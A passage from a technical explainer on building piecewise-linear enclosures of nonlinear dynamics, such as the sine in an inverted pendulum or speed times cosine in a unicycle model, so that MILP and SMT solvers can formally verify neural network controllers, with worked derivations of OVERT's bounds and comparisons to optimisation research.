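# Piecewise-linear enclosures of nonlinear plant dynamics in MILP and SMT verification of neural network controllers

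## What problem does a piecewise-linear enclosure solve?

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to control physical systems. The network reads measurements, such as the angle and speed of a robot arm, and returns the force or torque to apply next. Before using such a controller where it could hurt people, engineers want a guarantee that the system never enters a dangerous state. Simulation cannot provide this guarantee because it covers only the starting states that were tested. Formal verification is meant to prove mathematically that a model of the system stays safe from every starting state in a given range.

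Many tools that can prove properties of large neural networks work only with linear and piecewise-linear relations, and the physics of most machines is neither. A piecewise-linear enclosure gives each curved term in the physics a lower and an upper bound made of straight pieces, so the solver can work with the bounds instead of the term.

### The closed loop and the pendulum

Control theory calls the system under control the plant. In discrete time, an update function $f$ maps the plant's current state $x_t$ and control input $u_t$ to its next state, and the controller $c$ computes the input from the state:

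$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = c(x_t).$$

A plant and a neural network controller in this loop make up a neural feedback system. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) adds to the formal definition a set of initial states, a number of time steps $T$, a bounded disturbance on each update, and a set $A(t)$ of states to avoid at each time step $t$. The system has the avoid property if no trajectory from the initial set is in $A(t)$ at any time step $t$ up to $T$.

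A good example to keep in hand is the inverted pendulum from Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, the paper behind one of the main families of enclosure methods. A mass sits at the end of a weightless rod, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque $u$ to bring the rod upright and hold it there. The state consists of the angle $\theta$ from the upright position and the angular velocity $\omega$. Without air resistance, the equation of motion is

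$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta + \frac{1}{m\ell^2}u .$$

Euler's method turns this into a discrete-time system by holding the rates of change constant over a short interval $\Delta\tau$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta\tau\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \Delta\tau\left(\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta_t + \frac{1}{m\ell^2}u_t\right).$$

With the benchmark's values, $m = 0.5$, $\ell = 0.5$, $g = 1$ and $\Delta\tau = 0.1$, the update becomes

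$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.2\sin\theta_t + 0.8\,u_t .$$

The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians (57 to 69 degrees) from vertical, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. Its angle must stay at or above −0.2167 radians for 25 time steps, so the controller may swing the rod up through vertical and overshoot by at most about 12 degrees, though Sidrane and colleagues describe the limit as about 15 degrees. They trained the smaller of their two controllers, which has two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, to imitate a classical optimal controller.

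Every neuron in those layers applies the ReLU function, $\max(x, 0)$, to a weighted sum of its inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and on each region the output is a linear function plus a constant. The angle equation in the update is linear. In the velocity equation, the terms $\omega_t$ and $0.8\,u_t$ are linear, and $u_t$ is the network's output. The only term in the update that is not piecewise linear is $\sin\theta_t$.

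### What the solvers accept

Verifiers usually check safety by searching for a violation. The solver looks for an initial state in the allowed range, and for angles, velocities and torques consistent with the update equations and the network, such that the angle falls below −0.2167 at one of the 25 steps. If it proves that no such values exist, the pendulum is safe for those 25 steps.

One kind of solver for this search handles mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, define a MILP as an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, so each constraint compares a weighted sum of the variables with a constant. Some variables may have to be whole numbers, and in verification these are nearly always 0 or 1. ReLU fits well because $y = \max(x,0)$ has two linear cases,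 $y = 0$ when $x \le 0$ and $y = x$ when $x \ge 0$, and a single 0–1 variable can select between them. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, write the whole function as four linear inequalities, which work once $x$ has known lower and upper bounds.

The other kind, the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, takes a formula that joins arithmetic constraints with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. It can also handle ReLU, whose two cases are joined by "or". Reluplex, an early SMT-style solver for ReLU networks, accepts only linear and piecewise-linear constraints.

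A MILP cannot represent sines or products of variables exactly. Once all its 0–1 variables are fixed, the remaining constraints define a region with flat sides. There are finitely many ways to fix these variables, so a MILP can exactly describe only a finite union of such regions. The graph of the sine is curved, so no finite number of flat pieces reproduces it. The same is true of the saddle-shaped graph of a product of two variables, $z = xy$. Multiplying a variable by a constant causes no problem because it is linear. Products of variables are common in practice; for example, a car's sideways and forward motion depends on its speed times the sine or cosine of its heading. SMT solvers for linear arithmetic have the same limitation.

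Some SMT solvers accept sines directly, but an enclosure can make a query much faster to solve. Sidrane and colleagues gave the pendulum problem to dReal, a solver for nonlinear problems over the real numbers, and it had not finished after 12 hours. Their own enclosure-based query took 77 seconds. They had to write the translation into dReal's input format themselves, and dReal was not designed for systems that evolve over time, so other nonlinear solvers might do better. But dReal probably failed for a reason that applies more generally. The 25-step query contains 25 sines and, with 50 neurons per copy of the network, 1,250 ReLUs. A method that can handle a few nonlinear terms can still fail because the ReLUs create too many cases to check.

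### Trapping the sine between straight lines

Let $f$ be a function of one or more variables and $D$ a region of its inputs, the domain. A piecewise-linear enclosure of $f$ on $D$ is a pair of piecewise-linear functions $LB$ and $UB$ with

$$LB(x) \le f(x) \le UB(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Each straight piece is a segment, and the vertical distance between a bound and $f$ is the enclosure gap, usually quoted as its maximum over $D$. To use the enclosure, the verifier introduces a new variable $v$ to stand for the sine, and replaces the equation $v = \sin\theta_t$ by two inequalities:

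$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.2\,v + 0.8\,u_t, \qquad LB(\theta_t) \le v \le UB(\theta_t).$$

For the pendulum's first step the angle lies between 1 and 1.2, where the sine bends only slightly, and one segment on each side does well:

$$LB(\theta) = 0.8414 + 0.4528\,(\theta - 1), \qquad UB(\theta) = 0.8913 + 0.4536\,(\theta - 1.1).$$

The lower line runs just beneath the chord that joins the two ends of the curve, and the upper line runs just above the tangent at its midpoint. Both lines stay within 0.005 of the sine on this domain. The update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so replacing the sine with any value between the lines changes the next angular velocity by at most 0.001.

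From a given state and torque, the original update leads to exactly one next state, while the simplified update allows a range of them, one for each permitted value of $v$. The original next state is always in that range, because $v = \sin\theta_t$ satisfies both inequalities. Since this holds at every step, any trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the simplified system. Therefore, if $R_O$ and $R_A$ are the sets of states that the original and simplified systems can reach, then $R_O \subseteq R_A$.

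A safety proof for the simplified pendulum therefore also holds for the original. If no trajectory of the simplified pendulum drops below −0.2167, none of the original's can, because every trajectory of the original is also a trajectory of the simplified pendulum. A method with this property is called sound. The guarantee covers only the modelled plant, here the Euler equations. A later section discusses how closely those equations follow a pendulum that moves continuously.

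A counterexample found with the enclosure does not necessarily hold for the original system. The solver may have used values of $v$ that differ from the sine, for instance one near the upper bound at one step and one near the lower bound at the next. If the modelled pendulum never swings below −0.216, a tiny accumulated error is enough to push the simplified trajectory past the limit, which produces a spurious counterexample. Sidrane and colleagues suggest running the original system from the starting state that the solver found. If that run also breaks the limit, the controller is unsafe. If it does not, the controller's safety remains undecided, and the usual remedy is a tighter enclosure.

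### Approximation without an error bound

An easier way to make the pendulum piecewise linear is to replace the sine with a single piecewise-linear function close to it. Early work on closed loops did roughly this. Akintunde and colleagues also illustrate their 2018 method on a pendulum, a version from a popular reinforcement-learning test suite. Their method can't check a system with a sine in it, so they assume a piecewise-linear approximation of the update function and use that instead.

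*Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, models the plant itself as a neural network fitted to data. The error tolerance in their analysis limits how far the computed output range may lie from the networks' true output range. It does not measure the difference between the plant network and the plant. Fitting a network is reasonable when only measurements are available, because there is no equation to enclose. In their experiments, though, the data came from simulating known differential equations, and the proofs cover only the fitted network.

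Sidrane and colleagues object that a proof about such a model supports no sound claim about the original system. Suppose someone replaces the pendulum's sine term between −1 and 0 with the straight line that joins its endpoints. At the safety limit, −0.2167, the line gives −0.182 and the sine gives −0.215. Gravity in the approximate model then pulls the overshooting pendulum away from vertical about 15 percent too weakly, so a controller that just manages to catch the approximate pendulum may fail to catch the one in the original equations. In that case, the solver would correctly report that the approximation is safe even though the plant is not. An enclosure could use the same line as its upper bound, but it would add a lower bound beneath the sine, so the solver would also have to rule out failures under the stronger pull.

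Sidrane and colleagues mention Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, alongside these two, but the objection doesn't apply to them in the same form. Their plant is piecewise linear by assumption, switching among a finite number of linear update rules, so a "safe" verdict applies to that plant without any approximation of its dynamics. The difficulty appears only if someone first linearises a nonlinear plant, such as a pendulum, to use their method.

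Papers that assume a piecewise-linear plant often describe this as a minor restriction, since nonlinear systems admit piecewise-linear approximations of any desired precision. The 2020 paper on non-deterministic environments makes this argument, and Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, call the assumption "insignificant". Such approximations do exist, but verification also needs a proven bound on the error of the particular approximation in the query. With that bound, the approximation can be turned into an enclosure. If $p$ is piecewise linear and $|f(x) - p(x)| \le \varepsilon$ everywhere on $D$, then $p - \varepsilon$ and $p + \varepsilon$ form an enclosure of $f$ on $D$. The framework of Hosseini and colleagues could use such a pair without modification, because its plant model already allows a set of possible next states and requires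 only that linear inequalities describe it.

### An enclosure holds only on its domain

The two lines above bound the sine for angles between 1 and 1.2, but the inequalities fail quickly outside that range. At $\theta = 0$, where the controller is trying to bring the pendulum, the lower line gives 0.389 and the upper line 0.392, while the sine is 0. A solver that used the lines there would replace the true motion with a fictitious one, so a "safe" result would not show that the real system is safe. Adding the domain to the query as a constraint doesn't help, because the solver would then exclude every trajectory that leaves the domain, including real ones, and could report no violation because it had excluded the violations.

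So at each step the verifier needs new bounds on the state before it can build the enclosure. The pendulum's angle after one step is $\theta_0 + 0.1\,\omega_0$, which can be as large as 1.22. At 1.22 the lower line gives 0.9410 and the sine is 0.9391, so the line is no longer a lower bound. The second step therefore needs an enclosure on a wider domain.

That first range follows from the linear angle equation alone, but the angle after two steps depends on $\omega_1$, which depends on the first sine and the first torque. To find the domain for the third sine, the verifier must therefore propagate the enclosure of the first sine, along with a range for the network's output, through the velocity update. Sidrane and colleagues note that any sound method of estimating the network's output range will work, such as interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits through the network layer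 by layer. Their algorithm alternates between enclosing the sine on the current domain and computing a box that contains every state the simplified system can reach one step later, on which it builds the next enclosure. If the box is larger than it needs to be, the next enclosure has to cover more of the curve, and with the same number of segments its gap is usually wider.

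## How is a tight enclosure of a one-variable function such as sine built?

A verifier that builds new enclosures at every time step needs a quick way to turn a function, an interval and a number of segments into two sound bounds. In OVERT, Sidrane and colleagues use the fact that a curve bending only one way over an interval lies on one side of all its tangents and on the other side of all its chords. They cut the interval into regions where the curve bends only one way. In each region they draw chords on one side of the curve and tangents on the other, placing the corners to minimize the area between the lines and the curve. They then join the regions and move both bounds slightly away from the curve to allow for rounding.

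### Splitting the domain where the curve changes its bend

A function is convex on an interval if its second derivative is never negative there, like $x^2$, and concave if its second derivative is never positive, like $\log x$. On a convex interval, a secant (a line through two points of the graph) is an upper bound on the function between those points, and every tangent is a lower bound. On a concave interval, secants give lower bounds and tangents give upper bounds.

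The second derivative of $\sin x$ is $-\sin x$, which changes sign at every multiple of $\pi$, so the sine is convex from $-\pi$ to 0 and concave from 0 to $\pi$. The change at 0 matters most for the pendulum, because once the rod is close to vertical, the range of possible angles usually includes 0 and the enclosure needs two regions.

Soundness depends more on this split than on any later step, because a missed sign change in the second derivative would put a tangent or secant on the wrong side of the curve, whereas badly placed corners only loosen the bounds. OVERT's code can find the convex and concave intervals of cosine, sine, exponential, logarithm, tanh, $c/x$, $c^x$ and $x^c$. For other functions, Sidrane and colleagues suggest differentiating symbolically and locating the sign changes with a certified root finder, or checking the finished bounds with a separate tool.

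### Where the secants should break

Let $f$ be convex on $[a,b]$, and let the upper bound consist of $n$ secants with breakpoints $a = x_0 < x_1 < \dots < x_n = b$. The bound meets the curve at every breakpoint, so the only choice is where to put the $n-1$ interior ones. OVERT chooses them to minimise the area between bound and curve. The area under $f$ is fixed, so this is the same as minimising the area under the secants, which is a sum of trapezoids:

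$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_{i-1}) + f(x_i)}{2}\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

An interior breakpoint $x_i$ appears in two of these trapezoids. Differentiating them with respect to $x_i$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\tfrac12\left[f'(x_i)(x_{i+1}-x_{i-1}) + f(x_{i-1}) - f(x_{i+1})\right] = 0,$$

and therefore

$$f'(x_i)\,(x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}) = f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_{i-1}).$$

Dividing both sides by $x_{i+1} - x_{i-1}$ shows that the slope of the curve at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the chord joining its two neighbours. Geometrically, the bound without the breakpoint $x_i$ would be that chord. Adding the breakpoint cuts off a triangle whose base is the chord and whose third corner lies on the curve. The triangle is largest when this corner is as far below the chord as possible, and at that point the curve is parallel to the chord.

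For $x^2$ the condition reduces to $x_i = (x_{i-1} + x_{i+1})/2$, so the breakpoints are evenly spaced. When the curvature varies, the breakpoints move towards where the curve bends more. With several breakpoints, the equation for each one also involves the neighbouring breakpoints. For three secants under the sine on $[0, \pi/2]$, the equations are $\cos x_1 = \sin x_2 / x_2$ and $\cos x_2 = (1 - \sin x_1)/(\pi/2 - x_1)$, which give $x_1 \approx 0.639$ and $x_2 \approx 1.123$. OVERT solves such systems numerically. An inaccurate solution doesn't affect soundness, because a secant between any two points of a convex curve is a valid upper bound between them.

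### Where the tangents should touch and break

Tangents bound the other side of the curve. Suppose $f$ is concave, so its tangents bound it from above, and consider a subinterval with midpoint $m$. The area under a straight line over the subinterval is the subinterval's width times the line's height at $m$, so the best tangent is the one lowest at $m$. Every tangent lies on or above the curve, so none can be lower there than $f(m)$. The tangent at $m$ has exactly that height, so it encloses the least area. Sidrane and colleagues give this proof in full.

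With a midpoint tangent on every subinterval, the total area under the bound is $\sum_i f(m_i)(x_i - x_{i-1})$, where $m_i = (x_{i-1}+x_i)/2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_i$ to zero gives

$$f(m_i) + f'(m_i)(x_i - m_i) = f(m_{i+1}) + f'(m_{i+1})(x_i - m_{i+1}).$$

The left side is the height of one tangent at $x_i$, and the right side is the height of the next tangent at the same point. The breakpoints must therefore lie where neighbouring tangents cross, which also makes the bound continuous. Sidrane and colleagues write the condition as $x_i = h(m_i, m_{i+1})$, where

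$$h(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\beta f'(\beta) - \alpha f'(\alpha) - \left(f(\beta) - f(\alpha)\right)}{f'(\beta) - f'(\alpha)}$$

is the point where the tangents at $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cross. Both midpoints depend on $x_i$, so this too needs a numerical solver.

If the solver stops short of the solution, the tangents no longer meet at the breakpoints and the bound jumps. For example, suppose the breakpoint for sine on $[0,\pi/2]$ is at $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$ instead of about 0.880, where the condition puts it. At this breakpoint, the tangent at $\pi/8$ reaches 0.745 and the tangent at $3\pi/8$ reaches 0.774. OVERT removes the jump by setting the corner to the larger height and redrawing the left segment up to it. The new segment lies on or above the old tangent, so the bound stays sound. For a lower bound on a convex region, OVERT takes the smaller height.

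The repair wastes an area of about 0.037 in this example. Keeping both tangents and moving the corner to 0.837, where they cross, would reduce this to about 0.025. That bound is also sound, because each tangent is an upper bound throughout a concave region, and so is the lower of the two.

### Joining the regions

At a point where the curve changes from convex to concave, the upper bound changes from secants to tangents. The secants end on the curve, but a tangent at an interval's midpoint lies above the curve at the interval's end, so the two parts would not meet. OVERT needs a continuous bound because it later writes the bound as a single formula of minima and maxima.

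Sidrane and colleagues solve this by making every bound touch the function at both ends of every region. Secant bounds already do this. For tangent bounds, the first segment becomes the tangent at $a$ and the last becomes the tangent at $b$, while the segments between them keep their midpoint tangents. The first breakpoint is then $x_1 = h(a, m_2)$, the last is $x_{n-1} = h(m_{n-1}, b)$, and the rest follow the earlier rule. With two segments, the only breakpoint is $h(a,b)$, where the two end tangents cross, so there is nothing to optimise.

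A single segment cannot satisfy this rule as an upper bound on a concave curve, because a line that meets the curve at both ends lies below it in between. The one-line upper bound for the pendulum's first step is sound but does not touch the sine at the ends of its domain, so OVERT would use at least two segments there.

The rule makes the computation easy because each region becomes a separate problem. Continuity does not require it, since the two parts of the bound could also meet slightly above the curve. The rule also applies at the two ends of the domain, where there is no neighbouring region to join.

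### The sine on a quarter period, with two segments per side

Sidrane and colleagues illustrate the method on the sine with two segments per region. The region from 0 to $\pi/2$, where the sine is concave, can be calculated by hand.

The lower bound consists of two secants with one breakpoint. The curve's slope there must equal the slope of the chord from $(0,0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$, so $\cos x_1 = 2/\pi$ and $x_1 = \arccos(2/\pi) \approx 0.881$. The sine at this point is about 0.771, and the lower bound is

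$$LB(x) = \begin{cases} 0.876\,x & 0 \le x \le 0.881,\\ 0.771 + 0.332\,(x - 0.881) & 0.881 \le x \le \pi/2. \end{cases}$$

The largest gap is about 0.042 on the first segment, near $x = 0.50$, and about 0.055 on the second, near $x = 1.23$. If the breakpoint were at the middle of the interval, $\pi/4$, the largest gap would be about 0.070.

The upper bound uses the tangents at the two ends, $y = x$ and $y = 1$. They cross at $x = 1$, where the sine is about 0.841, so the gap there is about 0.159. Because of the touching rule, this is almost three times the largest gap below the curve. The table compares this upper bound with others that also use two tangents.

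| Points where the two tangents touch the sine | Crossing point | Largest gap | Area between bound and sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and $\pi/2$ (OVERT's rule) | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.071 |
| 0 and 1.164 (touching only at 0) | 0.758 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| $\pi/8$ and $3\pi/8$ | 0.837 | 0.074 | 0.025 |
| 0.440 and 1.225 (least area, no touching rule) | 0.880 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

Two free tangents at $\pi/8$ and $3\pi/8$ cut the largest gap to less than half its size. Most of the loss comes from the touching rule at $\pi/2$. If the domain runs from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, the bound has to join a neighbouring region only at 0, so the rule can be dropped at $\pi/2$, and that alone would halve the gap.

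The rule does have one advantage here, since $y = 1$ keeps the upper bound from exceeding the sine's true maximum, whereas the free tangents allow values up to 1.074 or 1.058. Its disadvantage also becomes less important as the number of segments grows. For a parabola, $n$ tangents that must touch at both ends have the same largest gap and the same area as $n - 1$ free ones, so the rule requires exactly one extra segment per region, which matters much more for a bound with two segments than for one with ten.

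### The margin for rounding

The bounds built so far touch the curve at the breakpoints of the secants and at the points of tangency. Rounding errors in the stored corners and slopes can push a bound slightly across the curve at these points, and a "safe" verdict would then no longer be a proof. OVERT therefore raises every corner of the upper bound by a small constant $\varepsilon$ and lowers every corner of the lower bound by the same amount. Each bound stays continuous because all its corners move together.

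In the sine example, Sidrane and colleagues use a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This puts the corners of the upper bound at heights 0.01, 1.01 and 1.01, and those of the lower bound at −0.01, 0.761 and 0.99. The largest gap between the sine and each bound grows to about 0.169 for the upper bound and 0.065 for the lower. Rounding errors in ordinary double-precision arithmetic are around $10^{-16}$ for numbers of this size, so a far smaller margin would probably be enough. The size of the margin matters more on narrow domains. For the pendulum's first step, a margin of 0.01 would raise the largest gap from just under 0.005 to about 0.015. Sidrane and colleagues say the margin "helps ensure" validity but do not derive a limit on the rounding error. A fully rigorous proof would need such a limit or an independent check of the finished bounds.

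### What "optimally tight" means

OVERT aims to minimize the area between bound and function, for a fixed number of segments in each region, among bounds that touch the function at the region's ends. Sidrane and colleagues call its bounds "optimally tight", and on the tool's project page they go further, describing it as "guaranteed to identify the tightest linear piecewise over-approximation". The heading on one of Sidrane's slides, "Area Minimal Piecewise Linear Bounds", is closer to the method's aim.

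Minimising the area of an enclosure is a different aim from minimising its largest gap. For the two secants under the sine, the area is smallest with the breakpoint at 0.881, which leaves a largest gap of 0.055. Moving the breakpoint to 0.93 reduces the largest gap to about 0.049 but increases the area slightly. The largest gap arguably matters more for verification, because a solver looking for a violation can choose the angle and the value of $v$ where the enclosure is loosest. Area measures the average gap over the domain, including angles that the system may rarely reach.

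The proof also does not fully justify the word "guaranteed". The midpoint argument shows that one tangent is optimal on a given subinterval. For the breakpoints, Sidrane and colleagues show only that their equations describe a stationary point of the area, which could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. They report that it appeared to be a minimum in practice, and they say the proof for tangents on an arbitrary concave function remains open.

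With a single secant breakpoint the gap in the proof is easy to close. The triangle argument applies directly, and on a strictly convex curve only one point lies farthest below the chord. With two or more breakpoints, a solution of the equations is still the best position for each breakpoint while the others stay fixed, but moving several at once may do better. Convexity alone doesn't rule this out. Take

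$$f(x) = |x| + 2\max\left(|x| - \tfrac12,\, 0\right)^2 \quad \text{on } [-1, 1],$$

which is convex with a sharp bend at 0. Breakpoints at $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ satisfy both secant equations and leave an area of about 0.271. Breakpoints at 0 and 0.7 leave about 0.198. Rounding off the bend slightly doesn't change the picture, so the example does not depend on the corner.

The functions on OVERT's list bend much more gently than this one, and a poor solution would only make the enclosure looser. Still, "optimal" describes what the method aims for and usually seems to achieve. Optimality also applies only within one region. In the examples, OVERT gives each region the same number of segments, even if one region is short and almost straight and the other is long and strongly curved.

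### Optimal bounds in the optimisation literature

Researchers in mathematical optimisation worked on this problem long before it arose for neural network controllers, because they also wanted to replace curved functions in large MILPs. *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions* (Rebennack and Kallrath, 2014) traces this work back to Rosen and Pardalos, who in 1986 bounded concave quadratic functions from below with evenly spaced secants and worked out how many they needed for a given error.

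Unlike OVERT, Rebennack and Kallrath fix the permitted error $\delta$ and look for a continuous piecewise-linear function with the fewest breakpoints that stays within $\delta$ of the original. They call such a function tight if its largest deviation is as small as possible for its number of breakpoints. At each breakpoint the function may lie above or below the curve by an amount the optimiser chooses, so it need not touch the curve there. They prove that the enclosure made by shifting the best approximation up and down by $\delta$ uses as few breakpoints as any with a gap of at most $2\delta$.

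This freedom makes the problem much harder because, without a split by convexity, a line may end up on the wrong side of the curve between breakpoints. Rebennack and Kallrath point out that even checking the largest deviation is NP-hard for an arbitrary continuous function, since it is as difficult as finding the function's global maximum. They impose the error limit on a finite grid, solve the resulting optimisation problem, search for the worst deviation between grid points, and refine the grid if that deviation is too large.

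A companion paper, *Computing Area-Tight Piece-Wise Linear Overestimators, Underestimators and Tubes for Univariate Functions* (Kallrath and Rebennack, 2014), uses the same measure as OVERT, the area between the bound and the curve, for a fixed number of breakpoints. One of its test functions is the sine from 0 to $2\pi$, which allows a direct comparison. With two segments per region, OVERT's rules give an upper bound that rises along $y = x$ to 1.571 at $\pi/2$, falls along $y = \pi - x$, and then follows two secants through the lowest point of the sine. Its area is about 0.897, and its largest gap is 0.571. Kallrath and Rebennack's best upper bound, also with four segments, has an area of 0.448 and a largest gap of 0.311, so the touching rule doubles the area here. The first paper gets an even smaller largest gap, 0.240, with only three segments.

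These bounds took far longer to compute, about 22 minutes for four segments and about 100 minutes for five, and the attempt with six segments ran out of time. This is too slow for a verifier that needs a new enclosure for every curved term at every step, although it could compute bounds for a few standard domains in advance. The four-segment bound also dips below the sine by up to 0.0005, because Kallrath and Rebennack accept violations of up to 0.001. A verifier would have to shift the bound upwards before using it in a safety proof, much as OVERT does with its margin.

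Faster methods exist that do not prove the number of segments is minimal. One of Rebennack and Kallrath's heuristics extends each segment as far as the permitted error allows before starting the next, and checks each one with a global search. In 0.7 seconds it approximated the sine over a full period with 13 segments and an error of at most 0.01. *LinA* (Codsi, Ngueveu and Gendron, 2021) also aims for speed, and treats the permitted error as a corridor around the curve in which the line pieces must stay. In both methods the user fixes the error and the method determines the number of segments, whereas in OVERT the user fixes the number of segments.

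The gain from careful breakpoint placement depends on the function. Warwicker and Rebennack found that on six functions, optimal breakpoints reduced the largest error by 84 percent on average compared with evenly spaced ones. On the quarter period of the sine, whose curvature varies only gradually, the gain from OVERT's two secants is about a fifth. OVERT's upper and lower bounds have different breakpoints, at 1.0 and 0.881 respectively. Kallrath and Rebennack also tested bounds that share breakpoints. For the sine with four breakpoints, sharing them raised the total area only from 1.490 to 1.502.

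In optimisation, the convex envelope of a function on a domain is the largest convex function that stays below it. Akinwande and colleagues, whose method uses OVERT's one-variable bounds, write that these bounds can be interpreted as instances of convex envelopes. This is accurate for each secant on its own subinterval, because the convex envelope of a concave function on an interval is the straight line between the endpoints, but it is not accurate for the whole bound. On $[0, \pi/2]$ the convex envelope of the sine is the single chord from $(0,0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$, which leaves a gap of about 0.211. OVERT's two secants can reduce this gap to 0.055 because together they form a bound that isn't convex.

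The upper bound on this region requires only the linear constraints $v \le x$ and $v \le 1$. The lower bound requires $v$ to lie above the first secant or above the second, depending on $x$, and a linear program cannot express that choice without a 0–1 variable.

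## How are products and functions of several variables enclosed?

The pendulum's only curved term depends on one variable, so bounding a single curve was enough. A product of variables needs more than that. Akinwande and colleagues use the unicycle, a simple model of a car, as their running example. Its state includes a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$, and one of its position coordinates follows

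$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,v_t\cos\theta_t .$$

OVERT's secants and tangents bound only functions of one variable, but $v\cos\theta$ depends on both speed and heading. A verifier can split the term into one-variable functions, bound the product directly with planes, store bounds at the points of a grid, or fit a piecewise-linear model to the whole term and prove a bound on its error.

The benchmark car starts in a box with speed $v$ between 1.5 and 1.51 and heading $\theta$ between 2.1 and 2.11 radians. The examples below mostly use a much larger box, with $v$ from 1 to 2 and $\theta$ from $\pi/2$ to $\pi$, so that the errors are big enough to see. The cosine falls from 0 to −1 on this range. Since $\cos\theta = -\sin(\theta - \pi/2)$, its graph is the quarter period of the sine from the last section turned upside down. With two segments per side, OVERT's upper bound is up to 0.055 above the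 cosine, and its lower bound is up to 0.159 below it. The examples leave out the margin for rounding.

### Rewriting the term as functions of one variable

Sidrane and colleagues reduce every update function to one-variable pieces by giving names to its intermediate results. Their algorithm starts from the outermost operation of an expression and works inwards:

- It leaves a single variable or a number as it is.
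- It gives a linear expression (which may include a constant) a new name, called an auxiliary variable, and records the equation that defines it.
- For a sum or difference, it rewrites both operands and then records a new variable for the result.
- For a function such as sine or logarithm, it rewrites the argument first and then records a new variable for the function's value.
- It converts a product or quotient of two variable expressions with the identities $xy = \exp(\log x + \log y)$ and $x/y = \exp(\log x - \log y)$, and rewrites what results.

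When the algorithm stops, every nonlinear equation sets a new variable equal to a function of one other variable. A second pass replaces each of these equations with two inequalities, as for the pendulum's sine.

The logarithm exists only for positive numbers, and on the test box the cosine is negative. Sidrane and colleagues therefore change variables so that each logarithm has the domain $[\xi, 1+\xi]$, where $\xi$ is a small positive constant. If $x$ lies in $[a,b]$, the rescaled variable $\hat x = (x-a)/(b-a) + \xi$ has this range. Substituting it into a product leaves $\hat x\hat y$ as the only nonlinear part, and the rest is linear. For $y = v\cos\theta$ on the test box, the full list of equations is

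$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= \cos\theta, & \hat v &= v - 1 + \xi, & \hat w &= a_1 + 1 + \xi,\\
a_2 &= \log \hat v, & a_3 &= \log \hat w, & a_4 &= a_2 + a_3,\\
a_5 &= \exp a_4, & y &= a_5 - (1+\xi)\,\hat v + (1-\xi)\,\hat w - (1-\xi^2).
\end{aligned}
$$

The equations for $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_5$ are nonlinear, so a single product of a speed and a cosine needs four one-variable enclosures. As with the pendulum, the result is sound because the true values satisfy every inequality.

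When $\xi$ is small, the logarithms need many chords. The second derivative of $\log x$ is $-1/x^2$, so its magnitude at the left end of the domain is $1/\xi^2$, which is 10,000 for $\xi = 0.01$. A chord of width $h$ near $x$ misses the curve by about $h^2/(8x^2)$, so the chords near $\xi$ have to be very short. Because $\log(cx) = \log c + \log x$, the gap left by a chord from $a$ to $ra$ depends only on $r$. To keep the gap within 0.01, $r$ can be at most about 1.33. The table shows how many chords this takes.

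| $\xi$ | Largest gap with a single chord | Chords needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2.12 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 3.98 | 25 |

If the chords lengthen in this way, each tenfold reduction in $\xi$ adds about eight of them. With chords of equal width, the domain would need far more, about 300 at $\xi = 0.01$, because the first chord can be at most 0.0033 wide.

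Some of this precision is unnecessary, because an error of $\delta$ in a logarithm multiplies $\hat v\hat w$ by roughly $1+\delta$, and the product is close to zero near $\xi$. But OVERT places the breakpoints of each curve separately, regardless of how later equations use it. The identity holds for any positive $\xi$. With $\xi = 1$ the product $\hat v\hat w$ can reach 4, so the logarithms need a gap four times smaller for the same error, and five chords are enough to achieve this.

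### Four planes around a product

The product itself has simple bounds on a box. Suppose $x$ lies between $x^l$ and $x^u$, and $y$ between $y^l$ and $y^u$. Then $x - x^l$ and $y - y^l$ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out $(x-x^l)(y-y^l) \ge 0$ gives

$$xy \ge x^l y + y^l x - x^l y^l ,$$

and the right-hand side is a plane. The other three pairings of a distance in $x$ with a distance in $y$ give the remaining planes:

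$$
\begin{aligned}
xy &\ge x^u y + y^u x - x^u y^u,\\
xy &\le x^l y + y^u x - x^l y^u,\\
xy &\le x^u y + y^l x - x^u y^l .
\end{aligned}
$$

Two lower and two upper planes form the McCormick envelope of a product of two variables, a standard tool in global optimisation. All four bounds hold at the same time, so a solver can impose them as ordinary linear constraints without any 0–1 variables.

To find the largest gap, measure positions in the box by $s = (x - x^l)/\Delta x$ and $t = (y-y^l)/\Delta y$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the widths of the box, so that $s$ and $t$ run from 0 to 1. The product lies above the first lower plane by $\Delta x\Delta y\,st$ and above the second by $\Delta x\Delta y\,(1-s)(1-t)$. The lower bound is the higher of the two planes, so its gap is the smaller of these distances. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, hence

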